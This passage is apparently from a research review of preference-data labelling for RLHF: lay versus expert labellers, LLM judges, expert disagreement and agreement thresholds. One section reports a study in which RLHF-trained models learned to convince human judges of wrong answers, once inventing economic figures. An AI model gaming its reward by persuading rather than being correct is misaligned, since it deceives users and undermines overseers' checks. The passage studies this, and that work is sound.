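Even then, the scholars' judges would favour the scholars' labels almost by definition, because the project aimed to apply a particular framework rather than represent what Muslims in general think. A fairer comparison would use questions with checkable answers, such as whether a response attributes an opinion to the right legal school.

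### Rewards that miss errors

Without a direct comparison, the best-known evidence on training with fallible human judgement is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They used programming problems and multiple-choice questions about long passages, both of which have known answers.

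The language model had to choose one of two answers to each reading question and argue for it. The researchers trained one reward model on earlier, untimed human judgements of such arguments and another on Arena users' votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically checked programs with a few simple tests.

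After training, 35 experienced readers judged the finished models' reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. These time limits did not apply to the people who supplied the training labels.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
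|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the reader cited those figures as a reason for agreeing.

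Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is the closest the study comes to comparing poor labels with reference labels, and it suggests that the faults came from the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But the correct answers came from untimed readers and full sets of program tests, not from experts labelling the same preference pairs.

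*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the original study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but training cut them to 482, which usually removed the evidence the language model needed. The reward models received no passage. Neither a lay reader nor an expert could reliably choose the right answer with so little of the text.

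Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes, with a newer language model that saw the full passage and reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower overall but still did not decline as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference.

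They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so those results still stand, though with some doubt. In the programming experiment, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the training set-up, which cut off their endings. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check them.

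A labeller without the passage is much like a lay reader of the warfarin answers. But lay labellers can usually check some claims, so ordinary lay labels would probably affect a model less than the labels in the original experiment did.

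## Who labels preference data in practice

Developers have had to choose their labellers without a direct comparison of lay and expert labels. In the projects that established the method, freelancers and crowdworkers did most of the labelling, and the machine-learning researchers running the projects checked it. Some later projects have recruited people with relevant degrees or jobs, and others have used language models to do the labelling.

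### Researchers as the reference

For OpenAI's paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labellers each picked the best of four texts. They chose the same text only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI took more care over labellers in its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first labelled many pairs themselves. New labellers then went through paid training, in which they sometimes learnt straight away which summary the researchers preferred and why. They kept the job if they worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers' judgements.

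On the pairs that researchers had labelled most, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed a comparison. They may have corrected real oversights or simply persuaded one another.

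The majority of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. If labellers and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two of them would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three labellers would agree with a researcher on 78%. The labellers therefore probably shared few errors that the researchers did not also make. Errors that both groups made would not affect these figures.

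That was a small risk for this material because about two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and most careful readers can tell whether a summary captures a quarrel between flatmates. Only about 2% came from Reddit's forums for legal and medical questions.

The prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were much more varied because many came from OpenAI's customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose by testing how well they recognised harmful answers and respected the preferences of different groups. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI also considered how well they agreed with researchers' labels, so those labels were again the standard.

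The agreement rates OpenAI highlighted for InstructGPT measure how often labellers agreed with each other. The contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the test made labellers more consistent.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers chose crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, on the theory that they would also be good judges of its answers. The researchers did not select for agreement with their own judgments. When they checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results.

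But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the requests, so they knew what they wanted. A researcher who later reads a request for help with a wedding speech has to guess what kind of speech the crowdworker had in mind. Some of the 37% disagreement may therefore come from researchers guessing wrong.

Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with broken web links that they could have checked with a click. They also preferred the trained model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers advise caution about this result, but it resembles the general readers' mild preference for AI prose in the study of literary style.

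Some companies use their own trained staff as the reference. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared an "Expert Group" of highly educated in-house labellers with people hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same label to 70% of 209 pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In most of the other disagreements, one group saw a tie and the other did not. The in-house group's expertise was in labelling, and the prompts included mathematics and logical reasoning, so the low rate of opposite choices doesn't show that either group could spot a faulty proof.

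### Hiring by subject

Nvidia divided the labelling of its open dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by subject. The 40,476 pairs fall into four parts, one of which covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The more than 6,400 labellers came from two companies, Scale AI and Translated.

| Part | Pairs | Share | Requirement for labellers | Supplier | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
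| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specialist qualification | Scale AI | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language | Translated | 0.857 |

Nvidia's researchers call the STEM, code and multilingual labellers specialists. The first two groups are domain experts in the sense used here, but the multilingual labellers are not, because they only had to be fluent speakers. Some may have been professional translators, since Translated is a translation company, but the project did not require it. Fluency is probably enough to compare two Korean answers about removing a wine stain, but perhaps not two literary translations.

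Three to five people labelled each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, where 1 meant the second answer was slightly better and 3 meant it was much better. They gave a short reason in English. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model.

The researchers calculated the high kappas in the table after removing disagreements. They dropped a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid. Otherwise they kept the three labels that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This filter would produce high agreement from almost any labels. If three people labelled every pair by choosing one of the six options at random, the filter would keep 28% of the pairs, and the weighted kappa for those would be about 0.83. The reported figure of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence of how well the labellers agreed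 before the filtering. The share of pairs kept would be a better measure.

The labels also differed between the two suppliers. In the three parts that Scale AI handled, they clustered around −2 and 2, meaning that labellers judged one answer clearly better. In the multilingual part, which Translated handled, they clustered around zero. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to give firm judgements, while Translated's labellers tended to hedge.

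They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations. But the code prompts came from ShareGPT too, and their labels still clustered around −2 and 2. This makes the suppliers a more likely explanation, although labellers may also find it easier to make firm judgements when one program runs and the other crashes.

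If the suppliers are the cause, a developer who bought lay labels from one company and expert labels from another could mistake a difference in house style for an effect of expertise. The difference could also affect training, because the formula Nvidia used for its standard reward models gives more weight to stronger preferences.

Nvidia also trained reward models on individual parts of the dataset and tested them on JudgeBench, where only one answer in each pair is correct.

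| Training data | Accuracy on JudgeBench coding pairs | Accuracy on JudgeBench knowledge pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General part only | 59.5% | 63.6% |
| STEM part only | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| Code part only | 54.8% | 74.0% |

Labels from the people with software experience helped least with code. The researchers attribute this to their guidelines, which asked these labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. If so, the problem was in the instructions rather than the labellers. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 42 coding pairs, so the gap between 54.8% and 59.5% is probably two pairs.

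Labels from people with STEM degrees did no better on knowledge questions than the general labels, though there were only about a quarter as many STEM labels. The two groups also labelled different prompts, so these results can't separate the effect of the labellers from that of the prompts.

Nvidia's researchers point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025. xAI advertised for "tutors" directly, while other specialists found work through suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable, which is reasonable because these companies could test the labels privately. However, job advertisements don't show how much the labels improved a model.

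### Prompts that labellers skip

A developer can also avoid needing expert labellers by leaving out the prompts that require them. Nvidia did not need physicians or lawyers for its dataset because it told all its labellers to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They would have skipped the question about warfarin and ibuprofen.

The data supplier Toloka helped produce a smaller dataset with a similar rule for a 2025 research competition. In *Modeling human preference*, Butenko describes leading the labelling of 1,242 pairs of answers from five models. Labellers judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, and explained each choice in two or three sentences. For truthfulness, they had to check the claims and give their sources. A typical pair took 10 to 15 minutes. Butenko told labellers to skip any pair that would take more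 than half an hour or that needed university-level knowledge of a specific field.

This is a sensible way to avoid labels that are little better than guesses, but it leaves the dataset with few of the pairs on which experts and lay labellers would be most likely to disagree. A model that predicted every label correctly could still be a poor judge of tax advice or chemistry answers.

The rule also depends on labellers noticing when they lack the necessary knowledge. They would probably skip a question about quantum field theory, because they could not follow the answers, but the warfarin question looks easy enough to attempt.

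Toloka also tested how well GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted the labels. It matched 49.6% of those for overall quality but only 17.95% of those for truthfulness and for safety. The test may have been unfair because the model had to predict whether people would prefer A or B, while the labellers could also answer "both are good", a natural label for two safe answers about looking after a wooden table.

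### Language models in place of people

Some developers have replaced human labellers altogether. Two preference datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used labels from GPT-4 because crowdworkers' labels had been unreliable. Nvidia's researchers object that such labels cannot be better than GPT-4's judgement and that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers above others. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict what companies do with the data.

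A model can be a good substitute for lay labellers. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the crowd's average rating better than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others (Krippendorff's alpha 0.583 against 0.320). When o3 and the crowd disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked time or subject knowledge.

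The results are less encouraging when models replace domain experts. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave four models the guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the models were 32 to 43 percentage points behind the experts, but this assumes that an individual expert would always match those labels.

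In the follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, newer models did little better. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts an average of 68.7% of the time on five of the six datasets. It matched them 86.5% of the time on whether a contract contained a particular kind of clause, but only 47% of the time on which of seven functions a paragraph served in a court decision. Two models that reasoned at length before answering, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, brought few significant gains.

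The researchers also had three models discuss their labels and reconsider them. Afterwards, the models agreed almost perfectly and were more accurate, but they sometimes settled on a wrong label even when one had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was especially unlikely to change its labels, whether they were right or wrong.

Neither study asked lay people to label the same texts, but Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) did, using preference pairs, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, then collected an answer to each from both GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten dietitians judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers. Ten lay people also judged each set, and GPT-4 judged both, with and without an instruction to act as an expert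 in the field.

| Who agreed on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

In both fields, GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay preferences. Jha offered the same explanation for the similar pattern in MultiPref, but neither study tested it. GPT-4 and the lay people may simply both have favoured detailed answers.

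The experts' comments raised problems that GPT-4 did not. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a patient.

The study is too small to support precise comparisons. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted prompts out of 25. If so, the instruction to act as an expert changed the result on one prompt in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts, but all the judgements in each field concern the same 25 pairs of answers.

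The cost of experts helps explain why such studies are small. Each dietitian and psychologist received a $75 gift card for judging 25 pairs, or $3 per pair, while lay participants received about $12 an hour. On commercial projects, Scale AI's pay depends partly on the expertise required and the local cost of living, according to Nvidia's researchers, and active labellers for Translated earn at least their local minimum wage.

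The diet and mental-health study also used GPT-4, now an old model, as its judge. The gap might well be smaller if the study were repeated with the much stronger 2026 models that Hossain and colleagues tested. But the repeat would still need dietitians and psychologists, because even a formal statistical test of whether a model can replace human labellers needs human labels for comparison.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend a compromise in which an LLM judge eliminates the weakest models and experts compare the rest. This would save much expert time when the weak models are obviously weak. It would work badly if the judge shared GPT-4's preference for detailed answers, because the judge could eliminate a model before the psychologists saw its short, careful answers, which they would have preferred.

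## How far experts agree with one another

One expert's labels are useful as a reference only if another expert would give much the same labels. The dietitians and psychologists in the previous section agreed on the better answer about three times in four, without correction for chance. In studies from 2026, agreement between experts ranges from almost none to a kappa of 0.80. Better instructions can resolve only some of the disagreement.

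### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate answers to 90 invented messages about mental health. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing a delusion, and varied in severity and directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, for a total of 360 answers.

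The psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on other answers and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer eight scores, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a written description of each score.

The researchers measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or inconsistency. A value of 1 means all raters gave identical scores.

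| Quality | ICC for one rater | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
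| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Across all eight qualities, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between answers. This is low even for psychiatry, where clinicians often disagree about patients they have met. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists differed most over suicide and self-harm, and their figures largely support this. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for answers about self-harm, though the average for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The lowest average was 0.461, for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only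 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

### Principles, strictness and wording

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists differed in principle, because their scores differed in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, whereas careless mistakes would have raised and lowered scores about equally.

Interviews after the rating gave possible reasons for the disagreement. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made them close the chat. Expert C thought an answer suitable for one cultural community could be wrong for another, and wanted the model to be open about its limits.

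The experts disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and no medical test or follow-up could show which is right.

But the wording of the scale probably made this clash worse. A score of 2 was for answers that lacked a disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 was for answers that clearly stated the model's role and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and doesn't say it came from an AI fits neither description. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would probably have produced much more agreement about what each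 answer contained, though A and C could still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer was necessary.

Another of the paper's arguments seems to rest on a misreading of its harm scale. A 5 on the printed scale means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C saw the least harm of the three. The paper interprets them as meaning that C saw the most harm, which would fit with C being the strictest on empathy and boundaries.

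The paper also overinterprets the negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries (−0.203), which it takes to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one psychiatrist gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither had distinguished between any of the answers.

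This matters for preference data because comparing two answers cancels out differences in strictness. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 4 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 2, both prefer the first answer. The study has four answers to each message, so each psychiatrist's scores could be turned into 540 comparisons. Agreement on those comparisons might be higher or lower than the ICCs suggest, and it would be more useful to anyone training a reward model.

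### Programmers' preferences

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* did collect comparisons, from a much larger panel of 73 programmers. Three programmers judged each of 2,944 pairs of Python programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The two programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments.

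| Difference between the programs | Pairs | Average gap between two programmers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Division into small functions (modularity) | 706 | 1.81 |
| Use of time and memory (complexity) | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

Two people picking uniformly at random from the six ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average. The programmers differed by at least that much on comments and by only slightly less on modularity. For one pair of programs that generated Fibonacci numbers, one programmer strongly preferred the version with a comment on almost every step, while the other two preferred the one with fewer comments.

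The programmers came closest to agreeing on readability, but the choice of pairs may explain this. The researchers picked pairs in which the more readable program was also the less complex one, so the programmers had two reasons to prefer it. A smaller gap between ratings can also mean simply that people avoided the ends of the scale. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* reports no chance-corrected coefficient, on the ground that subjective preferences have no gold standard. That is a fair reason not to treat any one programmer's labels as correct, but a coefficient would still have helped show how far the programmers agreed.

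Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the split over comments. To take part, the programmers had to pass a test by correctly identifying which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, was more modular or was more complex, with no mistakes allowed. The main task also told them how the two programs differed. They could evidently see the difference but disagreed about which version they would rather work with.

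Some of the disagreement about complexity arose instead because GPT-5 and some of the programmers had assumed things the problem didn't state. The researchers found this when they looked closely at 20 pairs on which at least one programmer had disagreed with GPT-5. One program might be faster on typical data and another faster in the worst case, and the better choice depends on what the program is for. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers confirmed that such choices depend on the project's requirements.

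### Scores that experts could not fully explain

If experts could write down how they judge, others could apply the same criteria. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, rating six qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later described their backgrounds, explained their criteria and gave reasons for their scores on a few examples.

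The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reproduce each expert's scores exactly. Without information about the expert, the model matched 2% to 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. With the best of the four methods for each expert, it matched 23% to 46%. For some experts, a few examples in the prompt worked best, while for others the researchers had to retrain the model.

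These figures measure how much each expert differed from the model, which is only indirect evidence of how much the experts differed from each other. Two experts could both be hard for the model to imitate because they shared a view that it lacked.

Experts' written explanations mostly made the model worse at imitating them. When the researchers altered the model using only an expert's background, its accuracy was between 20% and 39%. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and raised it for only one. When the researchers also added the experts' reasons for example scores, accuracy was again below the background-only figure for seven of the nine.

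Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge, which they couldn't put into words. Alternatively, the experts may have described criteria they settled on only after scoring. The result could also reflect the method, which its developers designed to correct facts in a model, not to teach it to judge. A human colleague might have made much better use of the same explanations.

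The results for individual qualities raise similar doubts. The model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness, which the researchers attribute to the outside knowledge and values involved in judging innovation. Yet it matched 34% for market size, which they also list among the qualities that often need outside knowledge. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would also do better than 4%. The model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low, so its low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the experts' judgements were especially hard to learn.

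The experts also rescored some of the proposals about three months later, and gave the same score only 37.5% of the time. Another 37.5% of the scores rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Those percentages would fit a sample of only eight scores, so the rate is very uncertain. Still, two experts can't be expected to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with their own earlier judgement, unless they discuss their labels.

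### Agreement on narrower questions

Experts have agreed much better in other studies, often because they were asked to judge something more specific. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. With so few replies, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. A single cut-off for agreement might therefore accept some of these experts' labels and reject others.

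*RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine-written text, reports a kappa of 0.71 among 36 people it calls experts in writing. Most had studied humanities or social sciences and many were still students, so they are not all language experts in the strict sense. Each scored texts that nine models wrote for the same instruction. If the models differed greatly in quality, agreement would have been easier than it was for the psychiatrists, who gave most answers good scores.

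Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, used three experts for each of four sets of online communities. Three sets were for people seeking support with eating disorders, on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and the fourth was for Russian speakers documenting a conflict. The experts judged 50 examples per set for relevance and authenticity, meaning whether a reply sounded like the community. The combined rankings from LLM judges correlated strongly with the experts' preferences. That would be unlikely if the preferences were close to random, but it doesn't measure how often the three experts agreed, or show that they would agree on whether a reply was good for someone with an eating disorder.

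The agreement in a study of answers to people with psychosis did not come from experts, though the study is sometimes treated as the most encouraging example. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer validated the user's delusion or failed to suggest professional help. They tried the questions on answers to three practice messages and rewrote the definitions that produced poor agreement.

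Two raters without clinical training then judged 64 answers on all seven questions, making 448 judgements each. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They discussed their disagreements and settled on a single label for each, which produced the consensus dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with that consensus with an overall kappa of 0.75, and agreed perfectly on whether the answer failed to refer the user to a professional.

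The study shows that clinicians can write questions that other people answer consistently. But those who wrote the questions had already decided some matters on which clinicians might differ. They counted any challenge to a delusion as a fault, although Reese and colleagues cite clinical guidelines that encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. They also counted practical advice and follow-up questions as faults. Psychiatrist B, who worried about cold answers that drive people away, might have objected to that, but the two raters could agree without considering whether these were faults.

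### Poor rubrics and small panels

The low figures in the psychiatrists' study can be blamed partly on its design. The boundaries scale was ambiguous, and the three psychiatrists answered the two harm questions so similarly (a correlation of 0.914) that they may not have seen them as separate. The ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, so adding some obviously dangerous answers would have raised it without any change in the psychiatrists' standards.

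The panel was also small, and the researchers had chosen its members partly for their different backgrounds. On boundaries, A and B differed by only 0.28 points on average, while C was more than a point below both. With another psychiatrist in C's place, the worst figure in the study might have been ordinary. Jafari and colleagues accept that other panels need to repeat the work before anyone draws broader conclusions.

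More psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ similar raters is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Averaging the scores of several psychiatrists raises the overall ICC from 0.269 for one to 0.525 for three, as the study reports, and would raise it to 0.77 for nine. For boundaries, reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists. Larger panels can therefore help, at least if the aim is a repeatable number, although Jafari and colleagues suggest they can't. Their better argument is that averaging A's and C's scores gives a standard that neither of them holds.

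The objection is weaker against the code study. Its 73 raters only had to state a preference, so there was little in the instructions to misread. The programmers still disagreed about comments as much as if they had chosen at random, and a better rubric could only have told them which style to prefer.

### Causes of disagreement and what removes them

These studies suggest four main causes of disagreement between experts, each of which calls for a different response.

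| Cause | Typical sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | An expert changes the label on a second look | Rechecking, or averaging several labels |
| Unclear guidelines | Experts describe an answer in the same way but score it differently | Separate, concrete questions and a practice round |
| Missing information | Experts imagine different users or purposes | Adding the missing details to the prompt |
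| Different schools or values | Experts agree on the facts and still prefer different answers | Choosing a standard openly, or keeping the labels separate |

When experts disagree because a prompt lacks information, their disagreement can easily be mistaken for a difference in values. Psychiatrist B said of the imagined reader, "I might imagine a different person than you do". Some of the disagreement might have disappeared if the prompt had given the user's age, history and access to care. Some would remain, because nobody knows whether a reassuring answer will help a person or delay their treatment by years.

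*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided language models. Agreement among the study's other human labellers fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the difficulty often lies in the text and not in the choice of expert. A dataset split equally between texts that divided the models and texts that did not would show about 77% agreement between experts, which would describe neither kind of text well.

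Researchers can separate slips from lasting differences by asking experts to label some items twice. If the experts hold the same view and only make unrelated mistakes, each should repeat their own labels about as often as they agree with one another. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they probably hold different views. The three psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so their ratings can't be checked this way, which is the main gap in the argument that their disagreement was principled.

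Discussion can correct slips and misreadings of the guidelines, but it can also produce agreement through persuasion, as may have happened when OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a procedure for collecting expert labels, recommends that experts first label independently, then discuss only selected disagreements. If the developer also keeps the original labels, anyone can see how much the discussion increased agreement.

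Where the experts differ in their values, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking them to state their approach before they start and keeping their labels separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user could be in danger or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

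## How to set an agreement threshold

If three psychiatrists can hardly agree on whether a chatbot's answer keeps within proper limits, it is not obvious how closely a crowdworker should have to match them. A developer still has to settle on some level of agreement, and the right level depends on the decision it is for. Agreement thresholds serve at least four:

- Admitting a labeller. The developer compares one person's labels with reference labels and keeps that person if they match often enough, as OpenAI did for its summaries.
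- Trusting a set of reference labels. Experts label the same items, and their agreement with one another helps to show whether their labels are fit to check anyone else's.
- Replacing people with an LLM judge. The developer compares the judge's labels with those of the people who would otherwise do the work.
- Keeping an item. Several people label one preference pair, and the developer drops it if they disagree.

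Mistakes have different consequences in each case. Turning away a good crowdworker wastes a little recruitment money. Accepting bad reference labels is much worse, because the developer will then reward new labellers for repeating the experts' errors. One threshold is unlikely to suit all four decisions, yet the same few recur across them.

### Where 0.60, 0.67 and 0.80 come from

The custom of requiring a kappa of 0.60 goes back to Landis and Koch's 1977 paper, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They labelled kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent terms for discussing an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed the same patients for multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Later researchers adopted the boundary between "moderate" and "substantial"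 as the minimum acceptable level of agreement.

The cut-offs for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* (1980). He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80. He and his colleagues had adopted this policy for a study of violence on television. He justified his cut-offs more fully than Landis and Koch did theirs, arguing that the standard should depend on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be. By that argument, a cut-off chosen for television drama should not be applied unchanged to advice about drugs.

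A kappa cut-off of 0.60 can give odd results, such as keeping crowdworkers' labels and rejecting experts'. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected ten datasets with several human labels per item, and five of these datasets sorted items into categories. Only one of those five, in which crowdworkers labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, had a kappa above 0.60 (0.74). Experts who judged emotional support for queer teenagers reached 0.53, and experts who compared chatbot conversations reached 0.49.

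### What a perfect labeller would score

A fixed cut-off can even be impossible to reach. Suppose that two experts each pick the better of two answers with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs of summaries. Setting the formula equal to 0.73 gives an $a$ of about 0.84. A labeller who never made a mistake would match one of these experts only about 84% of the time, because the expert is wrong on the rest.

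The table gives the same calculation for other labellers and for a panel of three such experts who decide by majority vote. The kappas apply when each label is the correct one for half the pairs.

| Labeller | Agreement with one expert | Kappa | Agreement with the majority of three experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84% | 0.68 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Another expert, right 84% of the time | 73% | 0.46 | 79% | 0.58 |
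| Right 75% of the time | 67% | 0.34 | 72% | 0.43 |
| Guesses | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 |

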